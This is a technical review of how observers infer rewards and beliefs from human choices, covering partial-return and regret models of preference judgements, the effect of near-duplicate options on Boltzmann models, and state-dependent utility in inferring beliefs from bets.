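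The problem arises even without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building in one step with a reward of −10, or in two steps that each have a reward of −4. The two-step route is better because its total is −8. If each of its steps had a reward of −6 instead, its total would be −12 and it would be worse. A judge who compares single steps and never makes mistakes prefers a step on the two-step route in both cases, so the judge's choices don't reveal which route is better.

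### Adding a constant can reverse the goal

Observers usually compare segments of equal length. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step then adds c times the length to both totals, so the difference between them stays the same. Under the partial return model, no number of such comparisons can reveal c, even if the observer makes mistakes.

Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless in an endless task, as Amin and Singh proved for optimal agents, and in a task that always lasts the same number of steps. But it can do serious harm in a task that may end early. In the grid example, adding 2 to every reward changes the reward per step from −1 to 1. Each segment's total changes from −2 to 2, so the model still gives the two segments equal probability, but the best policy is now to stay away from the goal for as long as possible.

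Comparisons based on regret would reveal the change. If every step really earned 1, reaching the goal would be a mistake, and a judge who knew this would prefer segments that avoided the goal.

Knox and colleagues found that in grid tasks of this kind, learning from partial return performed catastrophically without a fix for the constant. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make every task last a fixed number of steps. A related fix adds steps with zero reward after the task ends. The observer can then use segments that include these steps to measure the other rewards relative to zero.

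The discount factor also has no effect on comparisons between one-step segments, because the partial return of each segment is just the reward for that step. The neighbour preferred different streets under reward B when γ was 0.9 and 0.5, but a judge comparing single steps by partial return would have made the same choices with either value. This matters because in most language-model training, people compare single replies, and each reply counts as one step.

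### How people judged a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The subjects learned to drive a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the trip. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin earned 1, and a roadblock cost an extra 1. The subjects saw these amounts as dollars and practised driving before they were asked to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

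The subjects could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. After they also removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred to hit the sheep, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

Each model's score was its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the subject's actual choice. Random guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the actual choice. Regret was a better model than partial return, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

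A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant. Whether the difference was 1 or 2, the subjects still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. The rank correlations were at least 0.3, which would be very unlikely if only partial return influenced their preferences.

Knox and colleagues then learned a reward from the subjects' choices. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. They had collected some of the pairs only to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

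This is good evidence against partial return as a complete account, but weaker evidence for regret in particular. The van always went where the driver sent it, and when chance plays no part, regret is the loss in expected return from the start of the segment to the end. So the results can't show whether people were judging the quality of the decisions or where the van ended up.

People may also respond to the style of a behaviour. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, each with its total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Some of that clumsiness may reflect regret, but some may be a matter of style.

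Simulated judges can't show how people choose, since they follow whatever rule the researcher gives them. Because of the delivery study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates its labels from changes in expected return, so its results add no independent evidence.

### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if judges go by regret but the observer assumes they go by partial return, the observer learns advantages and mistakes them for rewards. The advantage of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The mistake arises because the two models have the same form, except that the regret model adds up advantages where the partial-return model adds up rewards.

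In the grid example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. The observer therefore undervalues steps away from the goal by 2, relative to steps towards it. Observing more choices makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this systematic error. The observer always undervalues actions with worse consequences, because it counts those consequences as part of the immediate reward.

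In the original environment, the error may do no harm. The best action in each state scores exactly 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and an agent reaches it by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are therefore unchanged. This is another case of potential shaping, since without discounting each advantage equals the true reward plus the expected change in V* over that step. The error can even speed up learning, because the agent can identify the best action from the immediate score alone.

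The error matters if the environment changes. Suppose the agent is ten steps from the goal and someone opens a tunnel two steps behind it that leads to the goal in one step. Under the true reward, going back earns −3 in total and carrying on earns −10. Under the learned scores, going back earns −4 even if the tunnel step scores 0, while carrying on earns 0, so the agent ignores the shortcut.

Estimation errors also cause problems in the original environment. The choices leave a constant undetermined, so the best action in a state may score a little more or less than 0. If a loop through the grid has a positive total, an agent that maximises its total will go round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will head for an ending even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed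 differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task brought the best scores closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

The 2023 paper also offers an explanation for why chatbot training works. Developers ask people to compare replies, fit a score to their choices, and train the model to produce high-scoring replies, as if the conversation ended there. This method ignores everything the reply leads to if the score is a reward. But if the score is an advantage, the judge has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, but the difference matters to anyone who later adds up the scores over a whole conversation.

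### When means look like ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that confusing future value with reward can be much more harmful. Its example has three states. An agent waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, moves to an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, and from there reaches a state with a positive reward before returning to the start.

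Suppose the prize is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that always moves on earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the observer sees how much the judge likes reaching the stepping stone and estimates its reward at 1 instead of −1. Under this estimate, staying there earns 1 per step, while going round for the prize earns only 21/102, or about 0.21. An agent trained on this estimate stays on the stepping stone forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

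In this model, judges score a segment by adding its rewards to the value of the state where it ends. If they compare single moves from the same state and the observer assumes they count only the rewards within the segment (the partial return), the learned reward for each state equals that state's value plus a constant. A state that leads to the prize then gets almost as much learned reward as the prize itself.

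This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the two papers score different things. Marklund and colleagues score each state, so the stepping stone gets credit for the prize however long the agent stays there. Knox and colleagues score each action in each state. In this example, staying on the stepping stone would have an advantage of about −1.2 and moving on an advantage of 0, so the agent would move on. An observer who restricts rewards to states for simplicity can therefore turn a harmless misreading into a serious one.

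### Judges who don't know the best behaviour

Regret compares a segment with optimal behaviour, so the judge needs some idea of what optimal behaviour is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and designed the delivery grid so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. Regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did. But their subjects had learned the rewards and practised on the grid, and someone judging advanced mathematics or a long piece of software may know much less about what optimal behaviour would be.

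*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which the judge is mistaken. A robot on a grid has to reach a treasure to its right. The judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers the segment in which it moves left. An observer who knows the grid and assumes that the judge does too will infer that something valuable is on the left.

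They propose fitting two functions, a reward r and the judge's own estimate V of what each state is worth. A segment's score is then its bootstrapped return:

Σ r(s, a) + V(end).

V doesn't have to be correct. It includes the mistaken judge's high estimate of the left-hand edge, and r still puts the reward on the treasure. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two artificial judges with the same goal, only one of whom believed that the robot could pass through walls.

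The table shows whether unlimited choices would lead the observer to a reward that matches what the judge wants, assuming the observer knows how the environment works.

| How the judge chooses | Observer assumes partial return | Observer assumes regret | Observer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
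| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming that judges compare behaviours by regret can also fail when they actually compare them by partial return. Suppose staying in a good state earns slightly less immediate reward than leaving it, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step earns a reward of −1. A judge who looks only at the immediate reward prefers leaving. If the observer treats that preference as a judgement about which decision is best, the agent will leave too.

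The bootstrapped model is the most robust of the three in theory, but it needs a lot of data. With three-step segments that ended in different states, the simulation needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than eight times as many as the delivery study collected. Marklund and Van Roy found that it helps to compare segments that end in the same state, because V(end) then cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards.

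### Models between partial return and regret

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes the judge knows less than a regret model requires. The judge adds up the discounted rewards in a segment and estimates how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving as it does now. In a task with a goal, the judge only has to notice that the agent is getting closer, and doesn't need to know the best route.

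The estimate may be wrong by up to ν. If the judge watches N steps in total, in segments of length L, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating how good a policy is will be at most

(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν.

Longer segments leave less for the judge to guess, so the second term shrinks, but fewer of them fit in the same viewing time, so the first term grows. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 reduces the judge's part of the error from 0.96ν to 0.61ν and makes the sampling part about three times larger. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best length did increase as the judge watched more steps in total. The judges were also simulated and followed the researchers' own model, so the tests don't show that people choose this way.

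*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to chains of reasoning. It argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where it seems to be heading, even when immediate rewards are the same.

Equal totals can also hide a conflict between goals. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets judges answer that two segments are equally good or that they can't be compared. Suppose one drive scores 5 higher than another on speed and 5 lower on safety. The differences add up to zero, as they would for two identical drives. In the paper's model, the probability of answering "incomparable" rises with the spread of the differences. With one reasonable choice of settings, a judge would call the two drives incomparable more than 99 per cent of the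 time, but would most likely call identical drives equally good.

An observer who discards every "can't tell" answer may lose evidence that the judge has more than one goal. But the judge may also answer this way because they are confused or haven't seen enough of the behaviour. Drago and colleagues model only conflicts between goals.

### Changing how people compare

If the observer's model doesn't fit the judges, another option is to change how the judges choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They aimed to change how people compared segments without changing what people wanted.

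The researchers tried three ways to encourage subjects to compare segments by partial return or by regret. They showed some subjects each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. They taught others to calculate one of these quantities before making any comparisons. For a third group, they changed only the wording of the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The version meant to encourage partial return asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the version meant to encourage regret asked which path reflected better decision-making.

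| Method | Subjects in each group | Moved choices towards partial return? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

Showing people the quantity requires already knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all. Training is more practical, but training in regret didn't carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. Subjects trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than those trained in partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained subjects already followed regret more closely than subjects trained in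 partial return followed partial return.

When subjects followed the model more closely, the learned rewards were usually better, but not always. Subjects trained in partial return followed it much more closely than untrained subjects did, yet the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return, which can leave the rewards that matter indistinguishable even when people follow the model closely.

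The groups were small, except in the first experiment. The statistical tests also count individual choices, and each person made dozens, so one or two unusual people could strongly influence the results.

A further experiment added chance, which can separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random. Ten subjects said which path reflected better decision-making. Ten others said which path they would prefer to start with, a question meant to make them consider where the van had ended up. Neither wording had a significant effect in the intended direction, but the second moved people significantly towards regret. Small changes in wording can evidently change the answers in ways the experimenter didn't plan.

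Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that an observer might deliberately collect both judgements based on partial return and judgements based on regret. The observer would learn from the first that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from the second that buying the ticket was a mistake.

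## Correcting for many near-identical options

The Boltzmann formula gives the wrong answer when several options are practically the same. Suppose the right-hand street leads into a park, where three equally good paths cross to the shop. Each of those routes has a return of 8, and so does the left-hand street. A walker with no preference between the streets might go left on half the days and take any of the park paths on the rest. But the formula gives all four routes equal probability, so it predicts that the walker will go left on only a quarter of days.

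### The duplicates objection

The problem is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a positive number assigned to it. If we write that number as exp(βr), Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula. A year later the economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection that, as *Debreu’s choice model* recounts, became known as the red-bus/blue-bus example. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. Then the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The bus passengers should split between the two buses, and the drivers should keep driving. Under Luce's rule, however, each option gets a third of the commuters, so a third of the drivers switch to the bus.

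This happens because Luce's rule fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two options, whatever else is available. Economists call that property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The private-reasons account of choice assumes that each option has its own reasons, drawn independently each morning. Three park paths therefore get three draws, and the best of three tends to be higher than a single draw. At β = 1, the soft maximum of three options worth 8 each is 8 + ln 3, or about 9.1, compared with 8 for one option. The mistake is in assuming independence, because most of the reasons for crossing a park on a given morning, such as sunshine, apply to all three paths at once, so a real walker gains little from the extra paths.

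### The size of the error

Suppose the walker treats k near-copies as one option and is indifferent between that option and the left-hand street. They go left half the time and take each copy with probability 1/(2k). An observer now fits a Boltzmann model with β = 1. Let d be the estimated reward for a copy minus the estimated reward for going left. The model's odds in favour of the park are k·exp(d) to 1, and the observed odds are even, so

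k·exp(d) = 1, which gives d = −ln k.

The true difference is zero, so the observer undervalues each copy relative to the lone alternative by (ln k)/β, which is 1.10 for three copies when β = 1.

The size of the error doesn't depend on what the walker prefers. If the park is really better by g, the estimate is g − ln k. With three paths, duplicates can weaken a preference for the park from 2 to 0.9, turn a preference of 1 into a very slight preference for the street, or exaggerate a dislike of 1 to 2.1. Other errors, such as a wrong β, can add to this error or hide it.

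The number of near-identical paths grows quickly on open ground. A 10-by-10 grid has 48,620 equally short paths between opposite corners. If a walker were indifferent between crossing that square and following a single alley, a Boltzmann model of whole routes would undervalue every path across the square by 10.8, more than the reward for reaching the shop.

Modelling the walk one step at a time helps if the walker, when leaving home, compares the ordinary maximum return of each option, because the best way through the park returns 8 however many paths there are. It doesn't help if each state's value is a soft maximum, because every extra path then makes the park more valuable to enter.

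### What people did when routes were added

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested how people choose among similar routes. People might already prefer left or right, so they used one group to measure any such preference. This group saw a grid with two equally short, mirror-image routes around a central obstacle. A third route ran through the obstacle, to catch anyone who hadn't read the instructions. Another group saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, which had the same length, colour and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

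Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed the attention check, which left 40 in the first group and 37 in the second. In the first group, 47.5 per cent went left, compared with 41 per cent in the second. The second group's share should have been 23 per cent if the added routes counted as full options, or 47.5 per cent if they did not count at all.

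The first group's odds of going left were 0.905 to 1. If the three right-hand routes together had the same total weight as n separate options, then 0.905/(0.905 + n) = 0.41, so n is about 1.3. An observer who fitted the Boltzmann model would therefore undervalue each right-hand route by ln(3/1.3), or about 0.84. Treating the three routes as a single option would instead overvalue them by ln 1.3, or about 0.26.

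The sample is small, though. Bobu and colleagues found that the result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from their own model's prediction of 47.5 per cent. However, their test treated the first group's result as exact. If we allow for chance in both groups, a 95 per cent interval for the number of options runs from about 0.5 to 3.3, which just includes the Boltzmann value of 3. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

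### Dividing by density

Their model, called LESS, starts from the Boltzmann weight of each behaviour and divides it by the density of similar behaviours:

P(x) ∝ exp(β R(x)) / Σ s(x, y), with the sum running over all available behaviours y, including x itself.

The observer describes each behaviour by a list of features, such as its length and its distance from an obstacle. The similarity s(x, y) is 1 when two behaviours have the same features and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the features move apart. (The paper's version has a constant in front, which cancels.)

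Three exact copies each have a density of 3, so each gets a third of its former weight and the group counts as one option. A behaviour with no near neighbours has a density of 1 and keeps its full weight. Partly similar behaviours fall in between. If each pair of park paths had a similarity of 0.65, each path would have a density of 1 + 0.65 + 0.65 = 2.3, and the three together would count as 3/2.3, or about 1.3 options. That matches the route study, but Bobu and colleagues made their prediction by setting the density of the right-hand routes to exactly 3.

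### Crowded and sparse regions

An observer who ignores density learns too little from some demonstrations and too much from others. Suppose the walker treats the three paths as a single option, and the observer thinks the walker is equally likely to prefer the park by 1 or the left-hand street by 1. The table shows how much one walk should raise the odds of the preference it suggests, and how much it actually raises them for an observer who uses the plain Boltzmann model.

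| The observer sees a walk | Odds should rise by a factor of | Odds under the Boltzmann model rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Through the park | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Along the left-hand street | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The park walk counts for too little as evidence because the walker could have taken two other equally attractive paths. The street walk counts for too much because the walker seems to have passed up three good alternatives.

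In one simulation by Bobu and colleagues, two demonstrations passed close to an obstacle, while the others kept away from both obstacles on the grid. The first two were in a crowded part of the feature space and the others in a sparse part. The Boltzmann observer gave almost no weight to the first two and inferred with high confidence that the agent wanted to avoid both obstacles. The corrected observer also assigned some probability to the agent not minding one of them. The Boltzmann observer's inference was correct, but it would have been confidently wrong if the two misleading demonstrations had been the ones in the sparse region.

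That example came from a larger experiment in which simulated people chose routes by either the Boltzmann formula or LESS, and the observer assumed one or the other. The experiment covered all four combinations. Each kind of simulated person produced 1,200 sets of demonstrations, with 150 random draws for each of eight reward functions. The observer gave the true reward a higher probability when the assumed model matched the real one. The correction therefore makes inference worse if people follow the Boltzmann formula.

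### Teaching a robot arm

A robot arm can move in too many ways to list, so programmers usually draw a random sample of movements and treat it as the full set of options. By chance, the sample may contain many movements of one kind and few of another. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide an arm as it carried a coffee mug, keeping the mug close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. They repeated each inference with ten different samples of alternative movements, in sizes from 10 to 1,000, and measured how much the conclusions varied.

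In the laptop task, using one person's demonstration at a time, the correction made the conclusions more consistent for samples of 10, 30 and 100 movements, but made no difference for 300 or 1,000. It had a similar advantage in the table task. In the task of keeping the mug away from the body, results with and without the correction differed significantly only for samples of 1,000.

When Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, the correction gave less consistent conclusions than the plain Boltzmann model. They suggest that among 12 demonstrations at least one is likely to land in a sparse region, where it dominates the Boltzmann inference whichever sample the programmer draws. This consistency doesn't show that the Boltzmann model is more accurate, because an observer who always follows the same unusual demonstration will keep reaching the same conclusion even if it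 is wrong. The researchers had no true reward to check the conclusions against.

In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) prove that, when people are perfectly rational, a robot becomes overconfident if it includes movements the person couldn't have made among the alternatives it considers, and learns too little if it leaves out ones they could have made.

### How much drivers discount extra roads

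Transport researchers have long corrected for overlapping routes. According to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), perhaps the most widely used model of route choice is path size logit, which penalises a route for sharing roads with other routes.

Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, put the penalty on junctions instead. A driver who reaches a junction with k outgoing roads loses κ ln k, where κ measures how much the driver dislikes having more options. If the k roads are equally good, they count as k^(1−κ) options. At κ = 0 this is the Boltzmann model, and at κ = 1 they count as a single option.

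GPS records of 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge gave an estimate of 0.20 for κ. In models that also included a term for overlapping roads, the estimates were 0.48 and 0.62. Three equally good roads count as about 2.4 options at κ = 0.20 and about 1.5 at κ = 0.62.

Like the route study, these figures suggest that a partial correction fits better than none or a full one. But they are indirect evidence, because the roads out of a junction are rarely copies of one another, and drivers may avoid complicated junctions because they are slow. The higher estimates also need some caution, because the models with both terms fit the trips slightly worse than the model with only the overlap term, and adding a term shouldn't worsen the fit.

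### Near-copies among chatbot answers

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they ask people to pick the best of several answers. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short ones from the language model GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the judges. 70 per cent of the time they asked it to pick the most informative answer, and otherwise the most concise one. They then used these choices to train a reward model, a program that learns to score answers.

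When the judges chose between one GPT-4 answer and one GPT-3.5 answer, the reward model almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. When they chose among three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, they still picked GPT-4 about 70 per cent of the time, but the reward model now tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The ln k formula predicts this reversal, because a preference of 70 to 30 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, and subtracting ln 3 for the three GPT-4 answers leaves −0.25.

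Asking judges to compare two answers at a time removes this error, but copies can still distort later training. Xu and colleagues discuss methods that treat the probability of a reply as its reward. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea that has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40 per cent prefer one that has 100. Training on these comparisons makes the chatbot 1.5 times as likely to produce each wording of the first idea as each wording of the second. Because the second idea has ten times as many wordings, the chatbot expresses the more popular idea only 13 per cent of the time. Long messages can usually be reworded in more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers.

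Copies can also distort rankings based on pairwise comparisons when the judges disagree with one another. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) notes that the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the data. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, prefer B to C 70 per cent of the time, and split evenly between A and C. A and B then tie, with average win rates of 55 per cent. Adding a near-copy of C raises B to 60 per cent and lowers A to 53, although the judges' preferences haven't changed. C rises from 40 to 43 per cent, so the copied answer isn't undervalued here. A single Boltzmann judge couldn't produce these percentages, and with enough comparisons from such a judge the copies would do little harm.

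Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so two near-copies split one share between them. They prove that adding a copy changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough, but the standard method doesn't have this property.

They tested the remedy on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies made art score highest instead of romance under the standard method, but barely changed the scores under theirs. They built this example to expose the problem, and they caution that it does not show how often near-copies distort real training data.

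### Who decides what counts as similar

Each of these corrections needs a measure of similarity, which an observer can't infer from ordinary choices. A walker who treats the three park paths as one option and is indifferent between the park and the street behaves exactly like a walker who treats them as three options and values each 1.10 less than the street. Whether an observer infers indifference or dislike therefore depends on whether they count the paths as one option or three.

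In LESS, the designer picks the features, and a formula sets the width of the bell curve from how spread out the sampled behaviours are. Neither comes from the people making the choices. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who judged similarity partly by where on the grid a route ran, without the observer knowing this. The correction still did better than the Boltzmann model. But they point out that if a feature hidden from the observer makes every option distinct, people will choose much as the Boltzmann formula predicts. For example, one park path might pass a playground and another a café. An observer who merged all three paths would then overvalue each by 1.10, the same error in the opposite direction.

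Researchers can also ask people what they find similar. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people see three robot movements and say which two are most alike, and the robot uses their answers to learn which features matter before it infers anyone's reward. This is probably better than a designer's guess, but people may see differences that don't affect their choices, just as commuters can tell a red bus from a blue one without caring which they take.

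Adding or removing options gives more direct evidence. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, point out that choices among routes can be related because the routes share roads, because a traveller has lasting tastes, or because many drivers are reacting to the same congestion. They want modellers to say which of these reasons they mean, and to name a test of how people switch between options that would distinguish their model from one with independent options.

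Closing two of the park's three paths for a month would be a simple test of this kind. If the walker has been treating the three paths as one option, they will still turn left on half of all days. If they have been treating the paths as three options and disliking each by 1.10, they will turn left on 75 per cent of days.

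## Telling beliefs and mistakes apart from wants

An observer who knows exactly which options someone compares can still misread their choices, because choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. Bets show this most simply. Suppose two walkers can bet on tomorrow's weather, and each bet pays x pounds if it rains and y pounds if it stays dry, with negative amounts for losses. One walker takes taxis in wet weather, so an extra pound is worth 2 units of utility to them in the rain and 1 unit in the dry. (Utility is the usual word for reward in decision theory.) The taxi user thinks the probability of rain is 1/2. The expected utility of a bet is therefore

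½ × 2x + ½ × 1y = x + 0.5y.

The other walker owns a good raincoat, values a pound at 1.5 whatever the weather, and thinks the probability of rain is 2/3. For the raincoat owner, the expected utility of the same bet is

⅔ × 1.5x + ⅓ × 1.5y = x + 0.5y.

Any given bet has the same expected utility for both of them. Either would accept a bet that wins £1 if it rains and loses up to £2 if it stays dry. If they chose by the Boltzmann formula with the same β, they would also make the same mistakes equally often.

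Bets reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state, which here is 1 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather. Any belief fits the bets if the utilities change to match. Someone who thought the probability of rain was 10 per cent would place the same bets if a pound were worth 10 in the rain and about 0.56 in the dry.

The difference shows up when beliefs change. If both walkers accept a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rain, the taxi user will risk losing up to £18 if it stays dry to win £1 if it rains, while the raincoat owner will risk only £9. The difference also matters to anyone using a walker's opinion to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

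Observers usually assume that a pound is worth the same in every state. For the taxi user, this assumption gives a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The inferred odds of an event equal the true odds times the value of a pound if the event happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. The observer therefore overestimates the probability of events in which the agent values money more, and underestimates how much the agent values money in those events, however many bets they watch.

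This problem arises when the weather changes what an extra pound is worth to someone. Simply disliking rain doesn't cause it. If rain makes them miserable by the same amount whatever they win, it lowers the expected utility of every bet equally, so their choices stay the same.

### State-dependent utility

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions under which a person's choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Many methods for inferring beliefs from bets still rest on his result. But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. When an outcome's utility varies with the state, decision theorists call it state-dependent.

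In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) works through a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann raised in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to infer his opinion of her chances from his bets. His utility from winning x pounds will be x if she lives and √x if she dies, because her death would make him more cautious.

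Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die. He can bet on her death, or on an event with a probability of 1/10 that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of £100, the bet on her death is worth ½ × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. With a prize of £9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her death. An observer who assumes that people bet on the more likely event would draw opposite conclusions from these two choices about which event he thinks is more likely.

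Savage's fourth postulate rules this out by requiring that the size of the prize not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Baccelli points out that the method of measurement needs this postulate, and that Mr Smith is not irrational for violating it. In another version, Mr Smith would give up all worldly things if he were widowed, so winning money would then have negative utility for him. He would therefore rather bet on an impossible event than on his wife's death, which violates a different postulate.

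An observer who sees these violations at least knows that something is wrong. The taxi user's bets show no such violations, because a model in which a pound is always worth the same fits them perfectly. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, stresses that the existence of such a model doesn't make it the true one. In his example, a neurological illness has paralysed a woman's husband, who may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is equally valuable to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. If it is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, because they could enjoy it together, she must think his chance is 82 per cent.

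Paying people for accurate forecasts has the same weakness. A common method, the quadratic scoring rule, deducts an amount that grows with the square of the forecast's error. Suppose the wife thinks her husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovering, and again values money twice as much if he does. Tsakas's formula implies that her best report is 18 per cent. A researcher could easily mistake this for wishful thinking. Tsakas warns that studies of wishful thinking are prone to this error because they ask about outcomes people care about.

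Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Imaginary choices, large prizes and proxies

Several proposed solutions use imaginary choices. For example, an observer could ask both walkers to suppose that the probability of rain is 1/2. The taxi user would still risk £2 in the dry to win £1 in the rain, but the raincoat owner would risk only £1. Their answers show what a pound is worth to them in each state, and their real bets then reveal their beliefs. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler developed a method of this kind. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) let the agent compare lotteries in different states, such as a prize in the rain and a prize in the dry.

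Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices. The drawback is that the observer must trust what people say they would do in situations they may never face.

Other methods use real payments, but their conditions are hard to meet. One of Karni's methods assumes that the utility of money is bounded in each state, and it approaches the true belief only as the prizes become arbitrarily large. A method by Jay Lu infers beliefs from many decisions made after independent signals. It suits a bank that approves thousands of loans, but not a wife whose husband is sick, because she has only one such case.

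Tsakas adds a second event, called a proxy, that is related to the first but that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. The observer asks the wife how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. The observer can pay her for accuracy on each question separately. The husband's health is fixed within each question, so the changing value of money no longer distorts her answers.

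Suppose she answers 80 per cent if he recovers and 40 per cent if he doesn't. Let q be her overall probability that he recovers. Since she knows that he had an even chance of getting the drug,

0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.25.

The probability that he received the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5, the probability that he received the placebo, gives 10 per cent, which is her belief about his chances of recovering without the drug.

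This works under four conditions. Once she knows her husband's health, the wife must not care which treatment he received, so a drug with nasty side effects would be a poor proxy. She must believe that the placebo leaves his chances as they were before the trial. She must accept that he had an even chance of getting the drug. And her two answers must differ, since otherwise every q solves the equation. Bets can test this last condition once we accept the first, but we have to judge the others by common sense. Tsakas replies that the observer can look for a proxy that meets the conditions. For example, if the placebo effect is a worry, a gene linked to recovery might work instead.

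The method can also magnify small errors. If the wife had answered 45 per cent instead of 40 to the second question, the result would have been 6 per cent instead of 10. If she had answered 35, it would have been 13.

### When agents can influence events

An older proposal is to study people who can influence the events they bet on. Economists call this moral hazard, as when someone with generous fire insurance becomes careless with matches. The economist Jacques Drèze first explored the idea in 1961. He and Karni both argued that such influence is enough to solve the problem of state-dependent utility.

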